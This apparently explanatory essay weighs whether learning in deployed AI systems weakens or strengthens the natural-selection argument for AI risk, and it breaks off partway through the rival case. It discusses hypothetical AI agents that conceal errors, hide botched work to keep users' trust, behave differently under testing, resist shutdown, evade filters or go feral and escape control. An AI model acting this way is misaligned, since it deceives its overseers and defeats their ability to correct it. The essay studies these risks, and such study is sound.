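# Does learning inside AI systems weaken or strengthen the natural-selection argument for AI risk?

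## The natural-selection argument and the ways an AI population can change

According to the natural-selection argument for AI risk, AI systems will come to favour their own spread over human interests, because the systems that spread best will make up a growing share of those in use. Developers build many AI systems that differ from one another, developers and customers copy some more than others, and later systems resemble the ones copied most. If deception or resistance to shutdown helps a system spread, those traits should become more common, whether or not any engineer wanted them.

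The better-known argument for worrying about advanced AI rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since it cannot reach the goal otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line the philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Instrumental convergence is about how one system reasons, whereas the evolutionary argument is about a population whose members don't have to reason about their survival. Boudry is a critic of the evolutionary argument, but he finds it strange that people neglected it for so long. Selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, he writes, and it works in software as well as in living things, while instrumental convergence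 depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

People get tattoos and learn chess, and their children inherit neither. Gabora and Kauffman (2016), in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, use these examples to explain that Darwin had to look beyond the individual's lifetime to the population because most of what an organism acquires during its life dies with it. By contrast, a program can copy what one AI system has learned into a thousand others, and some systems keep learning while customers use them. People who have thought about this disagree on whether such learning makes natural selection a poorer guide to the future of AI or a more worrying one.

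### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states wears down the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems meet three conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness.

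On variation, Hendrycks expects many advanced AI systems rather than a single dominant one. An army, a company and a private person want different things from an AI, so each will adapt a general model to its own purposes. He also notes that a group of differing models tends to be more accurate than any one of them, which gives developers another reason to keep several. Variation could also affect safety. In one of his hypothetical stories, most firms give their agents the rule "don't break the law", while a few less scrupulous firms write "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind of agent may seldom break the law, but it does better when an undetected breach is advantageous, because the first kind lacks that option.

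Retention means that each new version resembles the one before it. Hendrycks includes cases where developers copy a model, adjust an existing one, or train a new one from scratch using the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. He also includes one AI imitating another. He says retention requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next, not biological reproduction. His list also includes AI systems that alter their own strategies and keep the ones that give the best results. This is learning inside one system, but he lists it with copying between systems as though the two were the same sort of thing.

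Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean the degree to which a system propagates. Accuracy and low cost raise fitness, but so does being hard to turn off or merely appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they already believe. He imagines two AIs, one easy to turn off and the other so entangled in a company's daily operations that turning it off would be a nuisance. The company is much more likely to turn off the first, so the second persists, even if it doesn't want anything.

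The premise about selfishness depends on an unusually wide definition. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the propagation of a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both, and it does so without malice. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless often counts as selfish by this definition. So would a cheap and accurate translation program that puts translators out of work, which is a real harm but not a catastrophe. To argue that selfishness could lead to catastrophe, Hendrycks adds premises about agents that are more intelligent than people, act with great autonomy and spread at people's expense. He also concedes in an appendix that selfishness in this sense does not entail seeking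 power or preserving oneself, since an agent can sometimes spread its information better by giving resources away to offspring.

Altruism evolves in nature, but Hendrycks thinks most of the mechanisms that produce it would not protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and he expects people to run out of things that a far more capable AI needs. Kin selection, the tendency of organisms to help relatives who carry the same genes, would lead AI systems to favour one another, because they share far more information with each other than with us.

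One objection to the natural-selection argument is that people choose which AI systems to build and keep, much as a farmer chooses which cattle to breed. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. Hendrycks gives this distinction less weight. He argues that a company that picks the more competitive model because its rivals would otherwise overtake it is acting on behalf of competition. On this reading, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

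Counting a customer's choice of product as natural selection makes the first premise easy to grant but the second harder, since what spreads then depends on what customers choose, and they may well choose honesty and obedience. Selectors may also get something other than what they think they are choosing. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, give the example of an experimenter who breeds rats by how often they bite the technician who picks them up by the tail. The experimenter may report having changed the rats' aggression when the breeding actually changed the sensitivity of their tails. A company that keeps whichever assistant its users rate most helpful could make the same mistake.

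Hendrycks takes it as settled that selection occurs once the three conditions hold, and treats its strength as the open question. Selection is stronger when AI systems are more numerous and varied, when economic and international competition is greater, and when the systems adapt faster. Learning was therefore part of the argument from the start. He warns that, after release, AI systems that adapt by themselves could change thousands of times an hour without supervision and acquire behaviours that no one saw in testing. He does not distinguish changes caused by learning from changes caused by selection.

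### The Lewontin conditions

The three conditions go back to the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Phenotypic variation: "Different individuals in a population have different morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors."
2. Differential fitness: "Different phenotypes have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments."
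3. Heritable fitness: "a correlation between parents and offspring in the contribution of each to future generations."

A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits. While the three principles hold, Lewontin wrote, a population will undergo evolutionary change.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarcity, and the argument about AI depends on both omissions. Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He also described selection among molecules. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original under particular conditions. In the presence of a chemical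 that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled in 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant in 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and an AI can likewise be called the "fittest" only relative to a particular environment.

Lewontin's third principle is slightly wrong as stated, because natural selection requires the trait to be heritable but not fitness itself. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a simple counterexample. Suppose tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to anyone's number of offspring from then on. Godfrey-Smith prefers Lewontin's 1980 wording, which says that members of a species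 vary in their traits, that the variation is partly heritable so that offspring resemble their parents, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Today, "the Lewontin conditions" usually means something close to this version, shortened to variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

Even that version hides an assumption about time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, where type A splits every day and type B every second day. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring shows no difference between the types, yet A plainly takes over. To capture this, biologists work out a growth rate $\lambda$ for each type from the equation

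$$1 = \sum_x \lambda^{-x}\, l(x)\, m(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the chance that an individual reaches age $x$ and $m(x)$ is the number of offspring it has at that age. For A the equation reduces to $1 = 2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For B it reduces to $1 = 2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41 a day. Starting from one individual of each, ten days give 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B, and A makes up 97 per cent of the population. Copying speed alone did that. Hendrycks relies on a related point when he writes that the number of generations matters more than the years that pass, and that AI generations could be very short.

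A second puzzle from Godfrey-Smith applies to software that people delete as readily as they copy. In a case he calls culling, disease kills more of type B than of type A for a time, and none reproduce. The proportions of the two types change, but he is inclined to say that culling alone is only part of evolution by natural selection, because no new individual has yet inherited a trait. Shutting down the worse half of a company's AI agents is culling. It becomes evolution by natural selection in the full sense once later agents inherit something from the survivors.

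Hendrycks restates the conditions more precisely in an appendix, following Godfrey-Smith. Individuals must vary in some trait Z; Z must covary with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, partly because Z causes the difference; and it must be possible to retain the variation "without developmental bias". Suppose tall plants leave more seed, but developmental bias makes every seedling grow up somewhat shorter than its parents. Selection favours height, yet the plants may still get shorter over the generations. Learning can counteract selection in the same way. If companies copy the bluntest assistants, but each copy then learns from its users to be tactful, the learning works against the selection for bluntness. The Price equation is the standard way to separate the two effects. It splits a population's change into a part due to selection and a part due to change within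 lineages (chains in which later members inherit from earlier ones).

### Variational and transformational change

Lewontin had his own names for the two kinds of change. In the 1983 essay, later reprinted in a book he wrote with the ecologist Richard Levins, he argued that Darwin's real break with the past was the form of his explanation. Earlier theories of history were transformational, meaning that they explained change in a collection by change in each of its members. Modern science explains the evolution of stars this way: the stars change as a group because each one passes through the same stages, from birth to red giant to white dwarf. Lamarck's theory of evolution had the same form. It held that giraffes acquired long necks because each giraffe stretched its neck and passed the result on to its offspring.

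Darwin's theory is variational, meaning that a population can change even if none of its members do. The members differ from one another, and the proportions of each type shift as some types persist and others disappear.

A class of thirty children who cannot swim in September but can by June has changed transformationally, because the same children are in it and each of them has learned. A town's restaurants can change variationally if none of them changes its menu, but the pizzerias open more branches while the steakhouses close, so that ten years later most of the restaurants are pizzerias.

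Gabora and Kauffman, who write about human creativity, distinguish Darwinian selection from ordinary choosing. Someone who has three ideas and picks the best has selected in the ordinary sense. For Darwinian selection, the person would have to start with, say, thirty ideas, ten each of types A, B and C, test them, and let the results determine how many further ideas each one gives rise to. The next round might contain fifteen ideas of type A, five of B and ten of C, and the process would continue until only variants of A remained. A laboratory that trains three prototypes and releases the best one is closer to ordinary choosing, while a market in which thousands of companies copy and modify whatever worked for others is closer to Darwinian selection.

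Hendrycks's argument requires variational change. It concludes that AI systems will acquire traits *because* those traits help them spread, and only sorting among differing systems favors traits for that reason. Learning changes the members themselves, in a direction that depends on what the learning process rewards. That might be correct answers, satisfied customers or finished tasks, which may not be what would make the agent's kind more numerous.

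Suppose a company runs a hundred AI agents, ten of which conceal their errors. Managers copy the agents whose reports look cleanest and retire the rest, until sixty out of a hundred conceal errors. No agent changed its conduct, and the company could have prevented the result by choosing different agents to copy. Now suppose the managers copy and retire no agents, but every agent learns from feedback that rewards clean reports, and fifty more begin to conceal errors. The total is again sixty, but this time the company would have had to change the feedback to prevent it. An auditor who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart. The second case also shows that transformational change does not guarantee good behaviour.

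Real cases mix the two kinds of change. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and his account includes both kinds without distinguishing them. Google Chrome displaced Internet Explorer as users switched, which is a change in proportions. He also writes that browsers evolve weekly as their makers patch bugs and close security holes, but in that case engineers are deliberately changing each browser in place. Lewontin wrote in 1983 that he knew of no historical process other than the evolution of living organisms that had the variational form. This is consistent with his 1970 paper, since a general principle can have few instances, but it is a reason to be cautious about the table in which Hendrycks lists languages, legal systems and car designs as Darwinian along with AI agents.

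Lewontin also thought the strict variational picture was too simple for biology. In that picture, mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, the environment sorts the results, and the organism plays no active part in either process. He objected that organisms help to make the environment that selects them. Beavers build the ponds they live in, and white pines in New England cast shade so dense that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them. Similarly, an AI system that makes its operators dependent on it would be changing the conditions for its own survival. The assumption that mutations arise regardless of need fits AI even less well, because a system that learns from its mistakes produces new behaviour in response to its needs.

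Theorists disagree about how much this weakens a selectionist account. Gabora and Kauffman argue that once acquired traits pass to descendants, they usually overwhelm selection, because thousands can accumulate within a generation while selection acts only between generations. Godfrey-Smith takes the milder view that natural selection can operate on directed variation, even when it is directed towards what is useful, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

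### What can change in an AI system after release

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. A company can run many instances of a model at once, each a separate copy with its own conversation or task. An agent is an instance with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and often a way to keep notes. Within-system adaptation is any lasting change in one system's behaviour through learning, wherever the change is stored. Continual learning is within-system adaptation that happens while the system is in use. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies adaptation by what changes (the model, its context and memory, its tools, or the overall architecture) and by when it changes (during a task or between tasks). Four of the places where a change can be stored matter most for the natural-selection argument.

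| Where the change sits | What writes it | How long it lasts | Whether other instances receive it | What resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context within a session | The user's messages, the output of tools, the model's own earlier text | Until the session ends or software trims the text | No, unless a person or program passes the text on | Starting a new session |
| Persistent memory | The agent itself, or software that summarises its sessions | Until someone deletes or overwrites the record | Yes, if they read the same store | Clearing the store or restoring a backup |
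| Skill files and instructions | Developers, users, or an agent with permission to edit files | Until the next edit | Yes, every instance that loads the file | Restoring an earlier version |
| Weights | A training process, normally under the developer's control | Until the next update | Yes, every instance that runs the new weights | Loading an earlier saved copy |

Context is the text a model has in front of it as it works. If a user explains early in a conversation that the company's financial year starts in April, the model will take this into account an hour later, although no weight has changed. Gao and colleagues would not call this self-evolution, because their definition requires a persistent effect on how the agent acts and excludes the passing effect of following an instruction. By itself, context also fails the heredity condition, because what the instance picked up is lost when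 the session ends. A lasting change can still begin there if the agent writes some of it down.

An agent with persistent memory writes down what it learns. The memory may be a text file, a database of past episodes or a user profile, and software puts the relevant parts back into the context when a later session starts. Gao and colleagues contrast this with older research on continual learning, which stored examples mainly to retrain the model, whereas an agent's memory directly affects what it does next. Two customers who start with identical agents can therefore have rather different ones after a few months, even though both agents still have the same weights.

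A skill file is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task, such as preparing the monthly accounts or testing a change to a particular program. It differs from a memory mainly in that its author intends other sessions, and often other agents, to use it. That makes skill files easy to copy, and a useful one can pass from one team to another with small changes along the way. Standing instructions work similarly but apply to everything the agent does.

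Changes to the weights alter a model most fundamentally and are the hardest to interpret. A person can open a memory file and see what it contains, but nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading a list of changed numbers. Weight changes also affect the most instances, since a developer who replaces the weights of a popular model alters every instance that runs on it at once.

Current products use some of these four more than others. All language-model assistants use context. Memory across sessions is now common in consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and coding agents commonly load instruction files from the folder they are working in. In 2025 Gao and colleagues described large language models as "fundamentally static", unable to adapt their internal parameters when they meet new tasks, and called fully autonomous self-evolution an aspiration and not yet the norm. That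 described the field as a whole a year ago, and some company in 2026 may let a product's weights change while customers use it. An outsider would have trouble telling, because a developer can collect records of use, train on them and release new weights the next morning. The customer would then see a product that changes with use, even though no running copy had altered its own weights and the developer had the chance to test the new version first.

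The word "evolve" in this literature needs some care. Gao and colleagues represent an agent system as $\Pi$, a bundle of architecture, models, context and tools. A self-evolving strategy $f$ takes the present system, the record $\tau$ of what it did on a task, and the feedback $r$, and returns a changed system:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

The designer tries to choose the $f$ that maximises the agent's total performance over the whole series of tasks. A single system changes step by step, and the number of copies is not part of the objective. In Lewontin's terms this is transformational change, whatever it is called. The survey also covers population-based methods, in which developers keep many variants and build on the better ones, and these are closer to Darwin's scheme.

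How an AI population changes depends partly on where the change is stored. An update to shared weights changes all instances together, as with Lewontin's stars, without making the instances differ more from one another. Separate memories make instances of one model diverge, which supplies the variation that Lewontin's first condition requires. Selection would also require some of the diverging memories or skill files to last longer or be copied more often than others because of what they contain, and later agents to take them up.

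### The two claims

One claim is that directed learning weakens the natural-selection argument. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems can meet a minimal definition of natural selection, but hold that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. On this view, the people who train, monitor and correct AI systems largely decide what those systems become, and can choose docility over selfishness.

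The rival claim is that learning during use strengthens the argument. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, says in its account of the paper by Müller and colleagues that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Applied to deployed systems, the claim is that learning produces new variants faster than anyone inspects them, and that selection among running instances and their memories can then act on those variants.

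## The case that directed learning weakens the argument

Sheepdogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. The dogs differ from one another, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others. So meeting the conditions doesn't determine whether a population's members will be savage or gentle. Boudry and Friederich build on this point, arguing that selfishness in animals came from a narrower process, in which nobody was choosing who would reproduce. The more that intelligent agents direct how AI systems change, the less reason there is to expect those systems to become selfish. Learning is one way to direct that change, because developers choose what it rewards.

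### Darwinian spaces

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. He treats each respect as a scale and calls the range of possible positions on these scales a Darwinian space. Clear cases of natural selection occupy one region of it. Marginal cases lie further out, such as slime moulds, which have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. One scale measures how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on accident. Another measures whether a small change in a trait makes a small or drastic difference to success.

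Boudry and Friederich focus on the dimensions where they think AI is unusual, beginning with the fidelity of copying. Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but imperfect, because sloppy copying loses useful traits and perfect copying produces no new ones. A cell at first makes about one error per 100,000 letters of DNA, and proofreading and repair reduce the rate in animals and plants to about one in ten billion or less per generation. Computers can copy a file of weights exactly, so a thousand copies of a model are normally identical. New variants may arise by accident, or designers may introduce them on purpose, but Boudry and Friederich find that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where they will come from. They don't consider that identical copies may also come to differ through what each one learns in use.

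AI systems can also change in larger steps than organisms usually do. Most genetic changes are small, so populations change gradually, although in rare cases a single mutation can give an animal an extra limb. Engineers can replace a whole architecture between one version and the next, and a self-improving AI could do the same. Blind selection takes many generations to build a complicated disposition, such as an instinct for self-preservation, and a half-formed disposition might not survive a redesign. It could survive, however, if it came from the training data and developers reused that data.

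Animals inherit traits from their parents, which biologists call vertical transmission, so their lineages branch and stay separate. Transmission is horizontal when traits pass between members of the same generation, and oblique when they come from older individuals who are not the parents. AI development involves a lot of both, because developers read one another's papers and reuse one another's code. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing of lineages weakens natural selection. But their own example of horizontal transmission in nature gives some reason for doubt, since bacteria exchange genes all the time and this has helped them evolve resistance to antibiotics. When traits spread horizontally, selection may act more on the trait and less on the organism that carries it.

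Boudry and Friederich give most weight to direction by intelligent agents, which can affect both variation and selection. Aircraft designers direct variation when they use their understanding of aerodynamics to try designs that are better than random ones, and whoever decides which designs to build in quantity directs selection. Boudry and Friederich consider directed selection more consequential. A dog breeder who can only wait for chance mutations still determines what the breed will be like by deciding which dogs have pups.

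Learning by itself directs only the variation. If agents learn from feedback but something other than human judgement decides which of them spread, people lack control over selection, which is the more important of the two controls. Boudry and Friederich are reassured less by the fact that AI systems learn than by the fact that people decide which of them to copy.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Farmers decide which bulls mate with which cows, so cattle qualify. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are at best partly domesticated. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral.

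By this test, Boudry and Friederich consider present AI systems domesticated. People decided what to build and release. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Whoever controls reproduction can choose which traits get passed on. Breeders who wanted obedient dogs killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, and got animals that are close to the opposite of selfish. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced them the same way. Boudry and Friederich expect AI companies to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance, which would put such systems at a reproductive disadvantage. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful AI, to the point where the products are annoyingly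 cautious and flattering.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems undergo natural selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding. To show that natural selection produces selfishness, he relies on what happens in the wild, where no one controls breeding. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a process meets Lewontin's definition, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will result.

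They make a similar complaint about the word "selfish". Talk of selfish replicators, they argue, is useful mainly where no intentional agent does the selecting. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into breeding more cocker spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears. This isn't strictly false, but it explains nothing beyond what we already know, which is that people find floppy ears irresistible.

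Boudry and Friederich cite aviation to dispute Hendrycks's claim that competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Airlines competed fiercely while flying became safer, because passengers wanted safe flights and governments regulated the industry. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards.

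Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. A regulator of nuclear reactors can concentrate on well-understood failures such as loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand a reactor far better than they understand a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI harder to regulate but give no particular reason to expect selfishness. The comparison is also weak because everyone can see when an airliner has crashed, whereas customers can't punish a company for an AI's deceit if they never find out about it.

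The argument assumes that AI systems don't evolve without human supervision. If they began to copy themselves unsupervised, with some source of variation, and to compete for money and computing time, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger. After many generations, they would expect systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. In his later essay, Boudry says it is plausible that some AI systems will go feral, through accident or malice, and that people would then find them very hard to eradicate, because each incomplete attempt would spare the ones best at evading it. He compares this to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won after decades, and expects obedient AI systems to help hunt the feral ones. He doesn't expect the feral systems to end the world. That prediction is much less secure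 than the argument about domestication, since it depends on the obedient systems keeping pace with feral ones that evolve.

### Selection on parameters and procedures

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues for a similar conclusion in *The Resource Frame* (2025), based on how machine learning works. He begins from the fact that evolution selects whole organisms. Every animal alive today descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Self-preservation evolved first, and intelligence evolved later to serve it.

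AI developers select parameters (weights) that reduce error on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures and datasets that reliably produce useful models. They never score a model on how long it has lasted. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, makes the adjustments, and repeats this many times. The program uses each version's errors to produce the next version. An animal's death, by contrast, affects later generations only by removing that animal from the breeding population.

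It can also be unclear what would be preserving itself. Drexler points out that many applications now combine dozens of models, each of which software runs only for a brief task. He expects AI systems to need lasting knowledge and skills as their tasks grow longer, but he doesn't think this requires a lasting self. His example is fleet learning, in which many deployed instances share parameter updates based on what all of them have encountered. If one delivery robot finds that a certain gate sticks, every robot in the fleet can learn to push it harder, and the fleet keeps that knowledge even if the first robot is replaced.

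Drexler's reply is effective against the idea that AIs fight for survival as animals do, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on that idea. In *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his textbook, the AI Safety Book, the level of selection relevant to AI is information. A dataset or a habit of phrasing can spread because developers reuse it, even if no model ever struggles to survive. Drexler also says that systems get deployed according to how well they serve human purposes. That is selection of whole systems, though people do the selecting, as in breeding. His argument is therefore better evidence of what current selection favours than of an absence of selection.

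Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, including survival. A language model can pick up such behaviour from human writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can also produce it. He calls this contingent agency because it depends on particular design choices, and he thinks developers can change it more easily than they could change a drive that everything else had evolved around. Boudry makes a stronger claim, that a desire for dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out the routes that Drexler lists.

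### The objections of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

Müller and colleagues criticised the comparison with domestication in their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry quoted and answered their objections in his essay about the brooms, then published a condensed version, *Domesticated, not feral*, as a commentary in the same journal. The essay is one side's account of the dispute, since Boudry chose the quotations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the commentary in July with a short letter, *Reply to Boudry*.

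Domestication seems to require a breeder, and the three authors object that AI increasingly has no single breeder. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that domestication can have many breeders, as when thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the dog breeds and crop varieties of medieval Europe. He adds that varied tastes should produce varied AI systems, making it less likely that they will all turn out selfish.

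The three authors also point out that a company may select for docility, but later users may select for other traits, such as holding people's attention or evading filters. Boudry accepts this, but says that the resulting harm would come from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that none of this is blind selection, but people can make each choice on purpose without controlling the overall result. If ten thousand spammers each copy whichever agent best evades the filters, the population of agents will become hard to filter, even if no spammer wants that. Variety among users doesn't help where their preferences agree. For example, most customers might prefer an agent that finishes the job without stopping to ask permission.

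Another objection is that people have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction, such as milk yield in cows. According to HUN-REN's account of the paper, people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity instead, which may erode that control. Boudry answers that people have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and that programs far better than any grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones.

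The chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring ambition. It is weaker evidence about control, because nothing a chess program can do would help it get around a restriction, while skill at writing software or finding security flaws might. The three authors' argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting anything. In their letter, Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An agent that must wait for approval before each step is easier to supervise than one that works alone overnight, but it gets less done.

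The letter also stresses that breeders of AI will see only outward behaviour. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour in tests, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says that breeders normally worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already noted that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

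People have domesticated things they don't understand, but that precedent doesn't show they can do so safely when a single failure does great harm. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of ten thousand tasks has about a one per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about ten times a day. A model could also behave differently when it is being tested, which a potato can't do.

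An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI which hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. For a Darwinian explanation to work, systems would have to become slightly more selfish with each generation, while designers failed to select effectively against the trait at any stage. They are right that deception can't explain where selfish aims come from, but such aims could arise in some other way, and selection could then favour the systems that concealed them.

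Müller and colleagues wrote that language models already show deceptive competence under ordinary safety measures, which makes it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception. He argues that models learn from human writing and will produce lies when a scene calls for them, much as they will declare their love in a romance. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave this way, so deceptiveness appears to reduce a model's fitness.

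In the later essay, Boudry goes further and says that nothing about a deployed language model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone, whereas a moth whose wings mimic something dangerous leaves more offspring if the trick works. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about retraining. If laboratories remove the deceptive behaviour they notice, then whether they notice it affects what future models are like. His claim is most plausible for a model with fixed weights and no memory, since a successful lie in one conversation won't create more copies of the instance that told it. It is less plausible for an agent that keeps its own records, because covering up a botched task may keep the trust of a customer who would otherwise have wiped the agent's memory and started again.

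In their letter, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They also cite experiments in which models copied themselves, which could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They argue that governments shouldn't wait for certainty before acting when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, citing opposition to nuclear power, which left countries burning more fossil fuel. He still endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and the two sides mainly disagree about how near the danger is.

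### From "directed" to "safe"

Even thoroughly directed AI development won't necessarily produce safe systems, because the people directing it may have harmful aims, and the more careful defenders of the argument don't claim otherwise. Boudry and Friederich say, for example, that an army that selects AI systems for their lethality has domesticated them in the full technical sense.

Drexler thinks selection pushes AI towards pleasing people, which he regards as a serious danger in its own right. Companies tuned social media feeds to hold attention, and the feeds did so, but they also brought addiction and political polarisation. Drexler worries that more capable systems will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of people's judgement and independence.

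People might also lose control of the process through the way they direct it. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, agrees with the critics that much of what drives natural selection seems weak or missing in AI, including large populations of variants and a regular supply of real novelty. He still expects control to pass gradually to AI systems, because companies protect their models from attack, obtain more computing power for them and hand them more decisions, all for ordinary business reasons. On this account, an AI could gain protection, resources and control without having a survival instinct or seeking any of them.

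AI systems might also direct their own development. Boudry and Friederich argue that systems which escaped human control could do this by planning, which would not be blind selection. They tentatively predict that natural selection will matter less as intelligence increases, because a superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its future to such a clumsy process. If they are right, Hendrycks has the wrong mechanism, but people would still have lost control, and their welfare would depend on the AI's goals.

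The argument from direction is strong against the claim that AI will be selfish because it evolves, but much weaker against the broader worry that AI systems will acquire harmful traits or escape control. That can happen even when people direct the selection.

### How far the argument reaches learning during use

Most of these authors write about how companies design, train and release models, and say little about learning after release. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry grants that some AI systems improve themselves without direct supervision, but replies that humans still decide. In the academic paper, Boudry and Friederich specify that humans decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Self-improvement doesn't trouble them as long as people control the systems' reproduction.

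A dog breeder who controls mating controls what the next generation inherits. AI systems can also pass on what they learn, so a company may decide exactly which model to release and still not control which notes its customers' agents write, keep and share. To have as much control as the breeder, the company would need to control the copying of memories and skill files as well as weights.

This argument applies best to Drexler's fleet learning, provided that the developer collects what the instances have learned, tests an update and decides whether to send it out. The developer is then still choosing what to pass on, as a breeder does, and the learning is part of that process.

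Hendrycks's natural-selection argument applies less well to an agent that keeps private notes at, say, an accounting firm. The accountants' feedback steers what the agent learns, but nobody compares variants and picks the best. The agent may acquire bad habits this way, but if no other agent inherits them, they don't support the argument.

The hardest case for Boudry and Friederich is one in which agents read and reuse one another's notes without anyone's approval. If people still control every copy of the weights, the model is domesticated by their test, but the notes are not, because agents reproduce them without supervision. Boudry and Friederich don't discuss a system that is domesticated in one part and feral in another. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to Müller and colleagues, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds between breeder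 and ecosystem settings. They also want assessors to examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it. An assessor who checked only who controls the weights would classify the note-sharing system as safely domesticated.

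## The case that learning in use strengthens the argument

Agents that reuse one another's notes without anyone's approval are the hardest case for Boudry and Friederich. They are also the best case for the rival claim, that learning in use makes natural selection among AI systems more likely. The reasoning behind that claim has five steps:

1. Instances of one model come to differ, because each learns from its own users and tasks.
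2. These differences appear faster than developers release new models.
3. Nobody inspects most of them.
4. Agents can copy what other agents have stored, so later agents inherit what earlier ones learned.
5. The instances and records that people and agents reuse most become a growing share of those in use.

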